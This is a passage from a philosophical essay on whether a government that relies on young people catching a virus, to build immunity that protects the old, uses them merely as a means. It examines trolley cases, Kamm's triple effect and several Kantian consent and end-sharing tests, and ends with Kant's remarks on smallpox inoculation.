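A defender of case 4 can use this to reply that a young man who has never had the virus might catch it next month and give it to his grandmother. If he catches it now, while she is safely isolated, he will be much less of a danger to her afterwards. Perhaps, then, the government is removing a threat he poses rather than exploiting his body. If he had emigrated before the epidemic, his grandmother would have been at least as safe, and the government would have had no reason to infect him. On this view, he is more like the spectator in the usher's way than the young man in the clinic.

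This is partly true, but how much depends on how people mix. If older people meet fewer people when the young are absent, an immune person protects them no better than an absent one would. If they have about the same number of contacts either way, each immune contact replaces someone who might have been infectious. The simple model behind the herd immunity threshold makes the second assumption, so in that model the presence of immune people does protect others. The threshold is a share of the population, so if everyone who had recovered moved abroad, everyone left behind would be susceptible and the virus could spread again.

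Kamm draws a related distinction between stopping people from making others worse off and requiring them to benefit others. Making an infectious person wear a mask does only the first. Making vaccinated people circulate in the community to form a protective "cocoon" around those who can't be vaccinated does the second. Herd immunity through infection involves some of both.

In the campus version of case 4, the government also uses the students before they recover, even if part of what it gains is protection from infections they might have spread later. No official infects anyone, so the plan depends on the students passing the virus to each other. People who are merely obstacles to a plan don't help carry it out. Most of the students were also no danger to anyone until they were infected under the plan.

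### Which trolley?

The researchers who worked out how best to redistribute infections in the Netherlands compared the choice to the trolley problem. In the standard version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Many people think he is allowed to turn it. The comparison captures an important feature of the researchers' plan, which infects people who would otherwise have escaped infection, so that a larger number are spared.

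However, the bystander in the standard trolley case doesn't need the person on the side track. If that track were empty, the five would still survive and he would be relieved. The Dutch plan does need the young people to be infected, because if they all escaped infection, nobody would gain the immunity that was supposed to protect the old.

In the Footbridge case, the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push a man off a bridge and into its path, so that his body stops it. Most people think this is wrong, and defenders of double effect say it is wrong because the agent intends the trolley to hit him. The case has the right structure for comparison with an epidemic, but it is harsher in other ways. The man was in no danger until someone pushed him and is sure to die, whereas young people in an epidemic already face some risk of infection and nearly all of them survive it.

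Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop case falls between the standard trolley case and Footbridge. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) describes a side track that curves back towards the five, so the trolley would kill them from the other side if it didn't hit the one person on that track and stop. The bystander only redirects an existing danger, as in the standard case, but he needs the one person's body to stop it, as in Footbridge.

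Loop is quite a good model of steering an epidemic. When a virus is already spreading, a government can turn it away from older people for a while. But unless enough people in its path have become immune, the virus may well come back, which corresponds to the loop in the track. Britain's advisers feared such a return when they warned of a second peak.

Thomson thought it permissible to turn the trolley in Loop, because she couldn't see how an extra bit of track could make such a difference. If she was right, people may sometimes use another person's body to stop a threat, even when this kills him. That would count against the doctrine of double effect and in favour of case 4. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson later changed her mind about the standard case, arguing in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley. Her earlier judgement about Loop is therefore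 a weak basis for a policy of infecting people.

None of these cases fits the older people who die when restrictions end. For them, Kamm suggests a case in which the five are on a large swivel table. Someone turns the table to move them away from the trolley, and their bodies strike and kill a person standing near the edge. Similarly, people released from a lockdown may infect others. An important difference, she adds, is that the lockdown was imposed to stop them from being a danger.

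The person by the table dies, but nobody uses him. The same is true of older people who catch the virus when shielding fails. It holds even in case 4, because the plan would go better if none of them became infected. So the people who can complain of being used are the young, who are the least likely to die. Older people may have a much larger complaint about being put at risk.

### Welcoming infections

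In case 3, a government reopens schools for the sake of teaching and is glad that infections among the young will make them immune. Being glad doesn't by itself mean that the government uses them, just as the runner doesn't use a stranger by enjoying their singing. But a government can also give the benefit a larger role in its decision, and Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is about such decisions.

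Kamm distinguishes doing something in order to produce an effect from doing it because the effect will occur. In her example, which Liao recounts, the hosts of a party want to have fun, but they wouldn't hold it if they had to clean up the big mess alone. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help. So they hold the party partly because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect* (Pruss 2020) describes the general pattern. An act has a good effect that the agent intends and a bad effect that he foresees. The bad effect leads to a further good, which he doesn't intend but which is one of his reasons for acting.

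Suppose a government wants to reopen schools but expects children to bring the virus home. It thinks this alone would kill too many older people for reopening to be worthwhile. It also expects the children's immunity to slow the virus in later months and save enough older people to make reopening worthwhile after all. The teaching is like the fun, the danger to older people like the mess, and the children's immunity like the help with cleaning. This government reopens only because infections will build immunity, but its aim is still to teach children.

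That is different from welcoming a bonus. If it turned out that infection gave no immunity, a government that saw immunity as a bonus would open the schools anyway, while one that relied on it would keep them closed. Both differ from a government that aims at infection:

| Government | Would it reopen if infection gave no immunity? | How would it see a reopening in which nobody caught the virus? |
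| --- | --- | --- |
| Case 2, infections regretted | Yes | As a relief |
| Case 3, immunity as a bonus | Yes | As a success without the bonus |
| Case 3, immunity as a condition | No | As a success, with no harm to offset |
| Case 4, infections intended | No | As a failure |

Kamm uses several tests to show that acting because of an effect isn't the same as intending it. Someone who intends an effect looks for ways to bring it about, tries another way if one fails, and avoids plans that conflict with it. In Loop, she says, someone could turn the trolley but refuse to give it an extra push if it were about to jump over the person on the track. He could even try to pull that person out of the way.

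These tests work rather well for governments. A government that opens schools and then hands out masks, improves ventilation and sends sick pupils home is probably not trying to infect anyone, but it probably is if it discourages masks because too few students are catching the virus.

Someone can pass these tests and still intend harm. Liao imagines a party guest whose mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray of nuts. The guest realizes that the enemy has a deadly allergy to them and passes the tray so that the enemy will die. The guest didn't look for a way to kill his enemy and won't try again if the enemy isn't hungry, but he still intends to kill him. A government might similarly intend infections without being willing to do anything extra to cause them.

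Liao also doubts that the distinction matters as much as Kamm thinks. Suppose a man invites a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant. He wants to enjoy the evening with his friend, but he would never have arranged it if he hadn't expected the friend to insist on paying. He isn't having dinner in order to make his friend pay, but he still seems to be taking advantage of him, even if he is prepared to pay if the friend doesn't offer. Liao thinks we can also be taking advantage of people when the help we expect from them only removes a drawback of our plan.

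Kamm answers that the guests in the party case only clean up a mess they make themselves, so the hosts end up no better off than if nobody had come. Schoolchildren are in a similar position, since their immunity offsets a danger they create by mixing, and they also get an education from the reopening. But a child who is still ill a year later has borne far more than his share of the burden of offsetting that danger, and the government counted on some children doing so when it decided to reopen.

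### Do intentions matter at all?

Thomson and Scanlon both deny that an agent's intentions make his act permissible or impermissible. Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thinks it would be very odd to tell him that it depends on what he intends. He needs to know what the bombs will destroy and whom they will kill. Scanlon argues that people deciding what to do should look at the reasons for and against the action, and that their intentions mostly affect what others should think of them.

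The objection applies easily to epidemics. Suppose a health minister who regrets every infection drafts an order to reopen schools, but resigns the night before she is due to sign it. Her successor, who is delighted that children will become immune, signs the same order. The same schools open and the same children fall ill as if she had stayed. It is hard to believe that the change of minister made the order wrong. *A problem for the doctrine of double effect* (Reibetanz, 1998) makes a related criticism of Quinn, arguing that people can do permissible things for the reasons he finds objectionable, and that his account would make those things wrong.

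Disapproval may also bias judgements about intention. Joshua Knobe's psychological research, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. People who already think that a reopening was reckless may therefore be too quick to say that the government meant to infect children. This is a reason to be cautious about the accusations against Britain's vaccine committee, for example.

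FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that the objection misunderstands the role of intention in double effect. He distinguishes a type of act from a particular instance of it. One way to develop this is to ask what could justify a policy of that type, whatever a particular minister wants. If the benefits of teaching are enough to justify the reopening, both ministers may sign the order, and the successor's delight affects only how we should judge him. But if the reopening would be worthwhile only because of the immunity it produces, any justification has to appeal to the usefulness of people's infections, whoever signs.

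This reply keeps most of what is plausible in the objection. It also makes the debate more practical, because outsiders can examine a government's figures more easily than its state of mind. They can recalculate the expected benefits, leaving out the immunity, and see whether the policy still makes sense.

Intentions themselves may also matter. McMahan describes a passer-by who finds an accident victim and could save him with first aid, at a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catching a fatal disease from his blood. If she stays back because of the risk, she does nothing wrong. But suppose she isn't worried about the risk and lets him die so that his organs can go to two friends of hers. That seems much worse, although in both cases he dies because she doesn't help. Thomson and Scanlon could reply that this shows only what kind of person she is. That reply is less convincing for a government, which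 makes a long series of decisions. A government that wants people to become infected has a reason to be slow to introduce masks and tests even when they become cheap, and over several months its policy is likely to differ from that of a government that regrets the infections.

### A verdict on each case

The government in case 2 doesn't use the people who become infected, because neither its plan nor its justification depends on them. But that alone doesn't make the plan permissible. Fischer and colleagues compare two people who move a bomb away from some valuable books. One sends an unsuspecting woman to carry it away, while the other carries it to her table himself and leaves her there. Only the first uses her, but both treat her about equally badly. A government that reopens schools must still have a good enough reason and do what it reasonably can to keep infections down, even if that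 reduces the benefit.

In case 3, the answer depends on whether the government needs the immunity to justify reopening. If it doesn't, it uses nobody, even if it welcomes the immunity as a bonus. If it does, it uses the people whose infections supply the immunity, or comes so close that the difference hardly matters. It may not want anyone to be ill, but it has counted their infections as a benefit to others.

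Britain's 2009 decision on chickenpox vaccination fits this description fairly well. The vaccine committee changed its mind once the evidence of a benefit to adults weakened, so the decision seems to have depended on that benefit.

The government in case 4 uses people in the full sense. It intends them to become infected, and usually to infect each other, so that their immunity will protect someone else. This is true even though the government hopes nobody will die and the young people might have caught the virus anyway. Whether it also wrongs them depends on the terms on which it uses them.

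## When does using someone become using them merely as a means?

A government that wants young people to catch a virus in order to protect the old is using the young, but people often use each other without doing anything wrong. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when using someone becomes using them merely as a means. Most start from Kant's two objections to borrowing money on a false promise to repay it: the lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing and cannot share the borrower's end.

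Without firm criteria for "merely", people can justify wrongful policies by adding that they also respect the people they use, as Patrone (2018) warns in *Treating Others as Means, but not Merely as Means*. The paper's example is the debate about saviour siblings, children whose parents conceive them partly so that their tissue can treat a sick brother or sister. In case 4, a government that keeps a campus open so that the students infect each other could similarly point out that it also educates them and pays for their doctors.

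### Can a student share the government's end?

Two people share an end if both are trying to bring it about, or have chosen to try. Many students would share the end of protecting the old. But Kant's lender might also have shared the borrower's ultimate end, so the test has to concern a more immediate end. Kerstein uses the term "proximate end" for what an agent aims to bring about directly by using someone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a violinist uses another person to improve her playing so that she can join an orchestra, earn a living and put her little sisters through college. Only the improvement in her playing is her proximate end. On the campus, the government first gets a student's infection from her presence, then her immunity a little later, and the protection of older people later still.

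A fair description of the government's end has to include the burden on the student. The government wants her to become immune by catching the virus. A minister might reply that the proximate end is immunity, which almost anyone would be glad to have. But the false promiser could similarly say that he only wants to have the money, which is fine with the lender. The lender cannot share that end once it includes never getting the money back, so the burden on the person being used has to be included in both cases.

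Whether she can share that end depends on what "can" means. One reading, from the Kantian philosopher Thomas Hill, is that she cannot share an end if it is logically impossible to do so. This fits the false promise well, given what a loan is. But a lender might expect repayment and still hope that the borrower defaults, because he would enjoy seeing the borrower's reputation ruined. The philosopher Lina Papadaki answers that a real lender must also want to be repaid.

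The reading handles muggings less well. Suppose a man points a gun at a passer-by and demands $100. She had been planning to give this man $100, but she doesn't recognize him. She shares his end, which is for him to have the money, but he is still mugging her. A test that misses muggings will also miss case 4, since it is logically possible for a student to want to catch a virus for her grandmother's sake.

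Christine Korsgaard, another leading interpreter of Kant, asks whether the agent prevents the other person from choosing whether to contribute to the agent's end. Lying to someone or threatening them with a gun can do this. The government also does this if it says that the campus is staying open only for teaching. Even a student who would gladly catch the virus to protect others can't make that choice, because she thinks she is only deciding whether to go to lectures.

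The standard objection to Korsgaard's test is a story about young men lost in the Rocky Mountains late in the afternoon, without water. They spot a hiker who seems to know the way and follow him down, keeping out of sight because they are embarrassed to need his help. They use his knowledge and prevent him from choosing whether to guide them, but it is hard to believe they wrong him.

Kerstein raises objections of this kind in *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), and Papadaki argues in *Treating Others Merely as Means: A Reply to Kerstein* (2016) that end-sharing and possible consent can both withstand them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she revises the test so that preventing someone's choice matters only if he has a right to make it. The hiker presumably has no right to decide who walks behind him. But applying the revised test requires a theory of rights, which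 Korsgaard may not have wanted.

The repair probably doesn't help the government. Being followed doesn't harm the hiker, whereas the student gets an illness that has about a one in 4,700 chance of being fatal, by the figures in the million-infection example. If people have a right to know about any of the ways others use them, they surely have a right to know about this one.

Kerstein has developed a third reading, based on what Kant says about rational planning. Anyone who wills an end must also will the necessary means within their power, or give up the end. For example, it would be irrational to set out to buy a house now and also to give the deposit to a niece. So a person cannot share an agent's end if it would thwart an end of her own that she would not give up even if she understood everything the agent's success would bring about. A patient who intends to attend his daughter's wedding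 cannot share a surgeon's end of removing his heart and lungs.

This reading seems to forbid competing in a tennis tournament. A player who tries to win needs opponents to defeat, so she uses them. Her opponent cannot share her end of coming first, because he wants to come first himself and won't give that up. By this test, she would be using him merely as a means even if she played fairly. One could reply that he entered the tournament freely, but that appeals to his consent rather than to whether he can share her end.

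On the campus, this test gives different results for different students. One has nothing planned for the next two weeks and wouldn't much mind a week in bed. Another has a final exam on Thursday, or lives with a father who has a weak immune system. The first student can share the goal of making her immune through infection, but the second cannot.

The test concerns ends that rule each other out, and a one in 4,700 chance of dying doesn't make it impossible to carry out one's plans. The risk of death therefore counts for surprisingly little. That looks like a defect in the test, since people reasonably care about small risks of death.

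The government doesn't know which students have plans that an illness would ruin. But the test can also be based on what the agent could reasonably believe about the person she uses. No minister could reasonably believe that an outbreak on a campus of twenty thousand would ruin nobody's plans.

### Does she have a real chance to refuse?

Onora O'Neill, a philosopher known for her work on Kant and medical ethics, developed the test of possible consent. According to this test, an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot consent to the use, and a person can consent only if she could have prevented the use by refusing. The test works best for deception and coercion. A repairman might lie about what is wrong with a customer's refrigerator to get her to authorize an expensive repair. She could have refused the repair, but she had no chance to refuse the deception. A mugger's victim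 knows what is happening, but he cannot prevent it by refusing, because the mugger will take his wallet anyway.

Kleingeld argues in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020) that Korsgaard's version of the test is too narrow. If an action fails only when its nature makes consent impossible, then taking a healthy man's organs passes, because an extreme altruist could agree to it. However, Korsgaard also holds that forceful actions "give their victims no opportunity to consent" (quoted in Kahn, *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*). In the transplant case, the surgeon asked the young man and he said no. If she operates anyway, she is taking his organs regardless of his answer, and nobody treated that way has a chance to refuse.

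O'Neill sometimes says that a person can dissent if she can "avert or modify" what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* points out that "modify" is too weak. Suppose a mugger demands all of a man's money, the man offers half, and the mugger accepts. The man has modified the robbery but hasn't consented to it. In an epidemic, nearly everyone can modify their exposure. A student can wear a mask in the library, and a cashier can wash her hands. These precautions make infection less likely, but neither person has had the chance to refuse to be part of the plan.

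Now suppose that the government announces why the campus is open, puts every lecture online and penalizes nobody for staying at home. A student can then stay at home and prevent the government from using her, so if she comes to campus anyway, the government doesn't use her merely as a means by O'Neill's test. This version of case 4 is the easiest to defend, but it differs in at least two ways from what most people would face.

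One is what a person would lose by refusing. A chemistry student who stays at home may lose a year of laboratory work. Most refusals involve some loss, but that doesn't always mean the person has no real choice. A waiter can refuse to serve a rude customer even though he will lose a tip. It seems to matter who created the loss, and why. The university is acting a little like the mugger if it fails absent students in order to keep them on campus, but not if they miss the work because the experiments can't be done at home.

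The other is whether people can avoid infection by refusing. The policy increases the number of infectious people in the town, so a student who refuses and stays in her room may still catch the virus from her flatmate, which gives the government the infection it wanted. The larger the share of the population a plan is meant to infect, the less refusing protects anyone.

Some people have even less chance to refuse. The law may require children to attend school, and a seven-year-old couldn't weigh up the choice even if she had it. At most, her parents can refuse for her, and only if they know why the school is open and are allowed to keep her at home.

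Key workers can refuse by resigning, but many cannot do without the wages. In her 2024 reply to critics, Kleingeld considers people who buy overpriced water or work in sweatshops because they have no other way to get basic necessities. She argues that their agreement is not genuine, because the seller or employer deliberately exploits their lack of alternatives. Her argument suggests that, in an epidemic, a government exploits cashiers' poverty if it wants them to catch the virus and counts on their being unable to afford to stay at home, but not if it keeps supermarkets open so that people can eat.

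People who don't know the policy's aim cannot refuse it, even if they are free to stay at home. A student who skips lectures because they bore him may escape infection through luck, but he hasn't refused the policy.

How far a government must go to inform people depends on whether the test concerns the principle the user acts on or the other person's actual ability to refuse. Kerstein imagines a taxi passenger who doesn't know that someone has hypnotized his driver into accepting every request. The driver cannot refuse, but the passenger seems to do nothing wrong. Kahn replies that O'Neill and Korsgaard are asking about the principle the passenger acts on, so the driver's condition is not a counterexample to their view. If that is right, a government that makes a clear announcement by email doesn't use a student merely as a means just because she deletes the email.

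### The jogger and the surprise party

In the best-known counterexample to O'Neill's test, a passer-by gives cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) to a jogger who has collapsed in a park. She is unconscious and cannot refuse, but he is obviously not wronging her. One could amend the test so that it applies only when the agent himself has made refusal impossible. The passer-by didn't cause the jogger's collapse, so the amended test wouldn't apply to him. But it also wouldn't apply to a man who sexually assaults someone whom a stranger has drugged.

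The amended test also seems too strict about harmless lies. Suppose you are planning a surprise party for your wife, and you lie to her sister about where you will be on Saturday afternoon because she would let the truth slip. You are using the sister to keep your wife from getting suspicious, and your lie makes it impossible for the sister to refuse. Some people think this uses her merely as a means, but many don't.

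The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lie seems innocent because the sister can share your end. She has nothing against your wife's being surprised. Kerstein's own proposal combines the two ideas. Roughly, an agent uses someone merely as a means if he could not reasonably believe either that she can consent to the use or that she can share his proximate end. Kerstein makes an exception for people who are themselves using somebody in this way, so the victim of two muggers may shove one of them into the other and run. Students who just haven't caught a virus yet don't fall under that exception.

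A minister might use Kerstein's combination to defend secrecy, saying that young people want to protect their grandparents but that announcing the plan would ruin it, as announcing the party would. The comparison fails because the reasons for secrecy differ. You keep the party from your sister-in-law because she can't keep a secret, whereas the minister keeps his plan from the students because he expects them to stay at home if they hear of it. That is evidence that many of them don't share his end.

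### Does it matter whether she has good reason to agree?

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit understood possible consent differently. He asked whether a person could rationally consent, meaning whether she would have sufficient reasons to agree if the choice were hers and she knew all the relevant facts. People have reasons to look after themselves and reasons to help strangers, and Parfit thought it is often rational to act on either.

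The most generous test for the government is whether the person being used could reasonably agree. In the million-infection example, it takes about 340 infections among people aged 20 to 39 to save one older person. An infected student would therefore take a one in 4,700 chance of death to contribute about one 340th of a rescue. She could reasonably agree to that, although she could also reasonably refuse. By this test, the government doesn't use her merely as a means, even if nobody asks her.

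But by the same reasoning, a surgeon who kills a healthy man for his organs might not be using him merely as a means. His death will save five people, which arguably gives him sufficient reason to agree, even if he refuses. Parfit reached a similar conclusion about the Footbridge case and, as Kleingeld notes, took it as grounds for rejecting Kant's principle. She thinks he should have rejected this interpretation of the principle instead, because Kant never suggests that people may steal or kill whenever the victim could rationally consent. If the surgeon's act may pass the test, then passing it does little to show that case 4 doesn't use people merely as a means.

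The student's risk is far smaller than the donor's, and she might well have much better reasons to agree than he does. That is a reason to ask her, but it doesn't explain why the government may decide for her.

### Did anyone ask her?

The most direct test is whether the person actually agreed to be used. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick and T. M. Scanlon have suggested versions of this test, in which using someone without their consent is using them merely as a means. By this test, both the surgeon and the mugger use their victims merely as a means.

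Kleingeld thinks Kant's view was close to this, but with the focus on the agent. On her account, an agent uses someone merely as a means if he does not make the use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on that person's genuine consent. To explain the focus on the agent, she imagines a genocidal dictator who selects people from an ethnic group for dangerous medical experiments. One of them agrees, because he is a committed utilitarian and believes the results will benefit humanity, but the dictator would have used him anyway. It would be odd to say that the dictator uses everyone merely as a means except him. The dictator would still be using people merely as a means if, to save trouble, she selected only those who agree, since she would then treat refusal as an inconvenience and not as a moral limit.

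Kleingeld finds support for this in lectures that Kant gave while writing the *Groundwork*. According to a transcript by someone who attended, Kant said that a servant under contract "must also will it". In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld connects the requirement to Kant's idea of freedom as independence from other people's arbitrary power over us. This explains why consent could matter even if the harm is small. The student would object that somebody else decided, at his own discretion, what to do with her body.

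Kahn disputes the textual evidence. In Kant's remark about the lender, "agree" translates *einstimmen*, which Kahn thinks is closer to "align" than to "consent". Kahn collects twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives, and finds that "consent" would be strained or nonsensical in sixteen. Kahn is probably right that the word alone doesn't establish a consent requirement. But Kleingeld also relies on what Kant says about loans and servants, where Kant does seem to mean actual agreement. In any case, a consent requirement could be a good moral principle even if Kant meant something else.

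The unconscious jogger is also a problem for this account. Kleingeld replied in 2020 that the passer-by doesn't use her, because his end is to save her life and his means is CPR. This reply depends on a narrow idea of using, since on the common account that Kerstein gives, a doctor uses even the patient she is trying to cure. In 2024 Kleingeld therefore added that rescuers may presume consent, because most people who collapse want to live. The presumption lapses if, say, the jogger turns out to have left instructions not to revive her.

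The same reply helps with a harder case. A patient arrives unconscious in an emergency room, only an experimental treatment could save him, and the doctor gives it to him as part of a study. Kleingeld answers that the doctor may presume the patient's consent to the treatment, but not to the study. Researchers usually ask the patient about the study as soon as they can, and drop his data if he refuses.

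None of this helps the campus government, because students are awake and it can ask them. Coming to lectures also doesn't amount to agreeing to catch a virus. On Kleingeld's account, people must consent to the particular way someone wants to use them and know which end they are serving. She makes a similar point about a man who revives joggers to become famous. He may presume that a jogger wants CPR, but not that she wants a picture of herself online with his hands on her chest.

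A government that hasn't asked thus uses all the students merely as a means, including any who would have said yes. A sincere belief that they agree excuses the government only if the mistake isn't its own fault. Kleingeld describes a careful researcher who is deceived when a volunteer's identical twin secretly gives consent in her place. The researcher has done nothing wrong. A minister who assumes that students know the plan because a newspaper mentioned it has been much less careful than the researcher.

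G. A. Cohen raises an objection that is harder for this account to answer. Someone bothered by the sun moves to where another person's body will block the light. She uses him as a sunshade without his consent, but surely does nothing wrong. It seems contrived to reply that everyone in a public place tacitly agrees to such things. The better explanation is that she takes nothing from him that he has a claim to, so he would have no grounds for complaint even if he found out and disliked it.

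The campus case differs from Cohen's because catching a virus is much worse than casting a shadow, and the virus has to enter the student's body. So Cohen's case shows that consent isn't always necessary, but it gives little reason to think consent is unnecessary here.

*The Use of the Formula of Humanity* raises a different problem. If Kleingeld applies the prohibition only to people whom the agent uses, then the other half of Kant's formula, the requirement to treat people as ends, should presumably have the same limit. It would then yield no positive duties towards anyone else, including the older people who catch the virus from students, since nobody uses them. Kleingeld, however, thinks that we must treat people as ends whether or not we use them. One of her critics, Oliver Sensen, gives the example of a mine whose runoff poisons a neighbour's well. Kleingeld replies that if the owner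 deliberately treats the neighbour's land as a dump, he uses the neighbour merely as a means. If he is just careless, he doesn't use the neighbour, but still fails to treat her as an end.

### What does the government owe her?

The sunshade case suggests that the test should depend on what people owe each other. Paul Formosa, who writes on Kantian dignity, normally requires actual consent, but not when people can't consent, when reason requires them to accept the use, perhaps to save their own lives, or when reason forbids them to accept it, as with slavery. These exceptions cover the unconscious patient but not the sunshade.

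Melissa Seymour Fahmy's simpler definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that one person uses another merely as a means if he uses her in a way that violates a duty he owes her. This handles most of the awkward cases. Nobody owes strangers a warning before standing in their shade or following them down a mountain. A tennis player owes her opponent a fair match, but not the trophy. The passer-by doesn't breach any duty to the jogger by reviving her, but the mugger does breach one to his victim.

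Such an account may be circular. A critic of case 4 might argue that the policy is wrong because it uses students merely as a means. On Fahmy's definition, he would first have to show that the policy violates a duty to them. This would already show that it wrongs them, so calling it mere use would add nothing to the argument.

Papadaki holds that you don't use someone merely as a means if they could refuse only by giving up the end of respecting humanity, which every rational person must have. Kahn objects that this explains one part of the Formula of Humanity by appealing to the formula itself. Her account also implies that if low-risk people had a duty to accept infection, a government could infect them without asking and still not use them merely as a means. Kleingeld rejects this. On her reading, you may not trick an egoist into giving to a good cause, even if he ought to give.

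Fahmy's definition can be defended against the charge of circularity if it is meant only to identify a particular kind of wrong. The word "theft" does this, even though you can't tell whether a man is stealing a bicycle until you know whose it is. "Merely as a means" could likewise identify the wrongs that people commit by using someone, as opposed to neglecting or insulting them. The reviewer of Kerstein's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews goes further and argues that Kantian principles must contain moral ideas, because nobody could apply them intelligently otherwise.

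The modest version has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by Japa Pallikkathayil, on which violating someone's rights, or denying that she has equal standing, is enough to treat her merely as a means. A thief who shoves a bystander aside as he escapes would then be treating her merely as a means, although he isn't using her for anything, and the phrase would lose most of its ordinary meaning. Fahmy avoids this by requiring that the agent actually use the person.

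Kahn would give up looking for conditions that determine when an action uses someone merely as a means. Kahn thinks this is a matter of judgement, which depends on the agent's intentions and the surrounding culture, and compares it to how American courts decide which punishments are cruel and unusual. Consent may help explain a judgement, but the judgement can't be derived from a formula. This is a reasonable description of how people judge, but it does little to help a minister and a student who judge differently.

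During an epidemic, a government seems to have a duty to be honest with students about a danger it is counting on, and a duty not to force a harmful infection on them without a very good justification. It probably doesn't owe them a closed campus. A secret plan violates the duty of honesty. Compulsory attendance may violate the duty not to force infection on students, depending on what can justify compulsion. A government that states its aim and lets everyone stay at home without penalty may violate neither duty. Fahmy's definition therefore gives much the same answers as O'Neill's test, but it also explains why being told and being able to refuse matter here and don't matter to a man casting a shadow.

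### Where the tests agree

In the following table, "yes" means that the test counts the people who catch the virus as used merely as a means. Case 3 is the version in which the government would not reopen without the immunity, because a government that would reopen anyway isn't using anyone, even if it welcomes the immunity.

| Test | Case 3, immunity as a condition | Case 4, infections intended | Case 5, people agree | Case 6, people have not agreed |
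| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing the end is logically impossible (Hill) | No | No | No | No |
| Sharing the end is irrational (Kerstein) | Yes, if illness would ruin their plans | Yes, if illness would ruin their plans | Rarely | Yes, if illness would ruin their plans |
| No chance to choose or refuse (Korsgaard, O'Neill) | Yes, if they don't know the aim or can't stay away | Yes, if they don't know the aim or can't stay away | No | Yes, unless they could have refused |
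| No sufficient reason to agree (Parfit) | Probably not | Probably not | No | Probably not, if enough lives are at stake |
| Use not conditional on consent (Kleingeld) | Yes | Yes | No, if a refusal would have stopped it on principle | Yes |
| Use violates a duty to the person (Fahmy) | Yes, if the government hides its reliance on infection or wrongly compels attendance | Yes, if the government hides its aim or wrongly compels attendance | Not usually | Almost always |

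The two tests that never give a clear "yes" also handle a mugging or a stolen heart poorly, so their leniency is weak evidence in the government's favour. Among the other tests, the answer for case 4 depends on details that a government controls. If it tells the students its aim and lets them stay at home, O'Neill's answer changes from yes to no. Kleingeld's stays the same, because students who come to class still haven't agreed to be infected. If the university moves the exam to a later month, Kerstein's answer changes for the students who were worried about the exam, but no other test's answer changes.

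People have the strongest complaint when they didn't know the aim, couldn't stay away and stood to lose something important by falling ill. A child may well be in that position if the law requires her to attend school while ministers say that schools are open only for her education. For adults who know the aim and can safely stay at home, the remaining dispute is mostly about whether turning up counts as consent.

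## Does it settle the matter if people agree to be infected?

In case 5, someone infects people who have agreed to it. Most of the tests for "merely" imply that this doesn't treat them merely as a means, because volunteers who know the plan and could have refused it have a choice that Kant's lender never had. But the Formula of Humanity also covers humanity "in your own person". Kant thought that people can treat themselves merely as a means, and he raised deliberate infection as a possible example. If they can, agreeing to be used can itself be wrong.

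### Kant on smallpox

Eighteenth-century doctors protected people from smallpox by deliberately infecting them with it. In variolation, which Kant's contemporaries called inoculation, a doctor took pus from someone with a mild case and put it into a healthy person, who usually had a mild case too and was immune afterwards. Hervé (2024), in *Kant à l'épreuve de l'inoculation de la petite vérole*, puts the death rate at 10% to 20% for natural smallpox and 0.25% to 2% for inoculation.

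Whether inoculation made someone safer depended on how likely they were to catch smallpox anyway. If inoculation killed one person in 100 and natural smallpox killed 15 in 100 of those who caught it, inoculation lowered a person's overall risk of death when their chance of catching smallpox naturally was more than 1 in 15, or about 7%. Hervé's least favourable figures raise that threshold to 20%, but smallpox was so common that most people's chance of catching it was higher than that. Still, anyone who died of inoculation might never have caught smallpox otherwise.

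Kant discusses voluntary inoculation in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), just after condemning suicide. In the translation in The Ethics of Suicide's *Immanuel Kant*, he writes that a man who has himself inoculated "risks his life on an uncertainty", although he does it to preserve his life. A sailor also risks his life, but he doesn't create the storm, whereas the inoculated man brings the illness on himself. Kant asks whether inoculation is allowed but doesn't answer.

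This is one of Kant's "casuistical questions", hard cases that he attached in short sets to his discussions of particular duties. According to *Kant's Casuistical Questions* (Ramsauer, 2026), there are eight such sets. Hervé thinks Kant left this question open on purpose. For Kant, ethics gives laws for the principles people act on rather than for particular actions, so each person has to decide about their own inoculation.

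Some of Kant's readers asked him for more guidance. Schulting (2025), in *Vaccination, Autonomy, and ‘Moral Recklessness’*, translates a letter that Count Fabian Emil zu Dohna wrote to Kant in August 1799. The count's fiancée had decided on inoculation after smallpox killed a nineteen-year-old in the family. He thought it was permissible, but he had read the passage about the sailor and asked Kant "what the law says". Johann Juncker, a professor of medicine who wanted to eradicate smallpox from Germany, asked Kant twice whether inoculation was moral.

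Kant began a reply in 1800 and never finished it. In one of the surviving drafts, he admits that people are in more danger from smallpox if they leave it to nature than if they infect themselves. But he thinks inoculation involves "moral recklessness", a danger of doing wrong that is greater than the physical danger. He asks in particular about children, who cannot judge for themselves. In another draft, he asks whether anyone may expose others to such a danger, with or without their consent, to bring about some good for humanity. Cases 5 and 6 raise this question, which he doesn't answer either.

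In his drafts, Kant suggests that providence uses smallpox and war to keep states from becoming overpopulated. If that counted against inoculation, it would also count against most of medicine.

*Kant e o teste de vacinas experimentais em seres humanos* (Borges, 2023) describes opposite interpretations of Kant's view of inoculation. Yvonne Unna holds that inoculation uses a person as a means and so cannot be moral on Kant's view. Werner Euler thinks Kant leaned towards allowing it, because it was more likely to save a life than to end one. Borges prefers Euler's reading, while Schulting thinks the texts don't settle the matter. Schulting seems right, since the published passage is a question and the drafts are unfinished notes that Kant wrote in his mid-seventies.

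### Using yourself merely as a means

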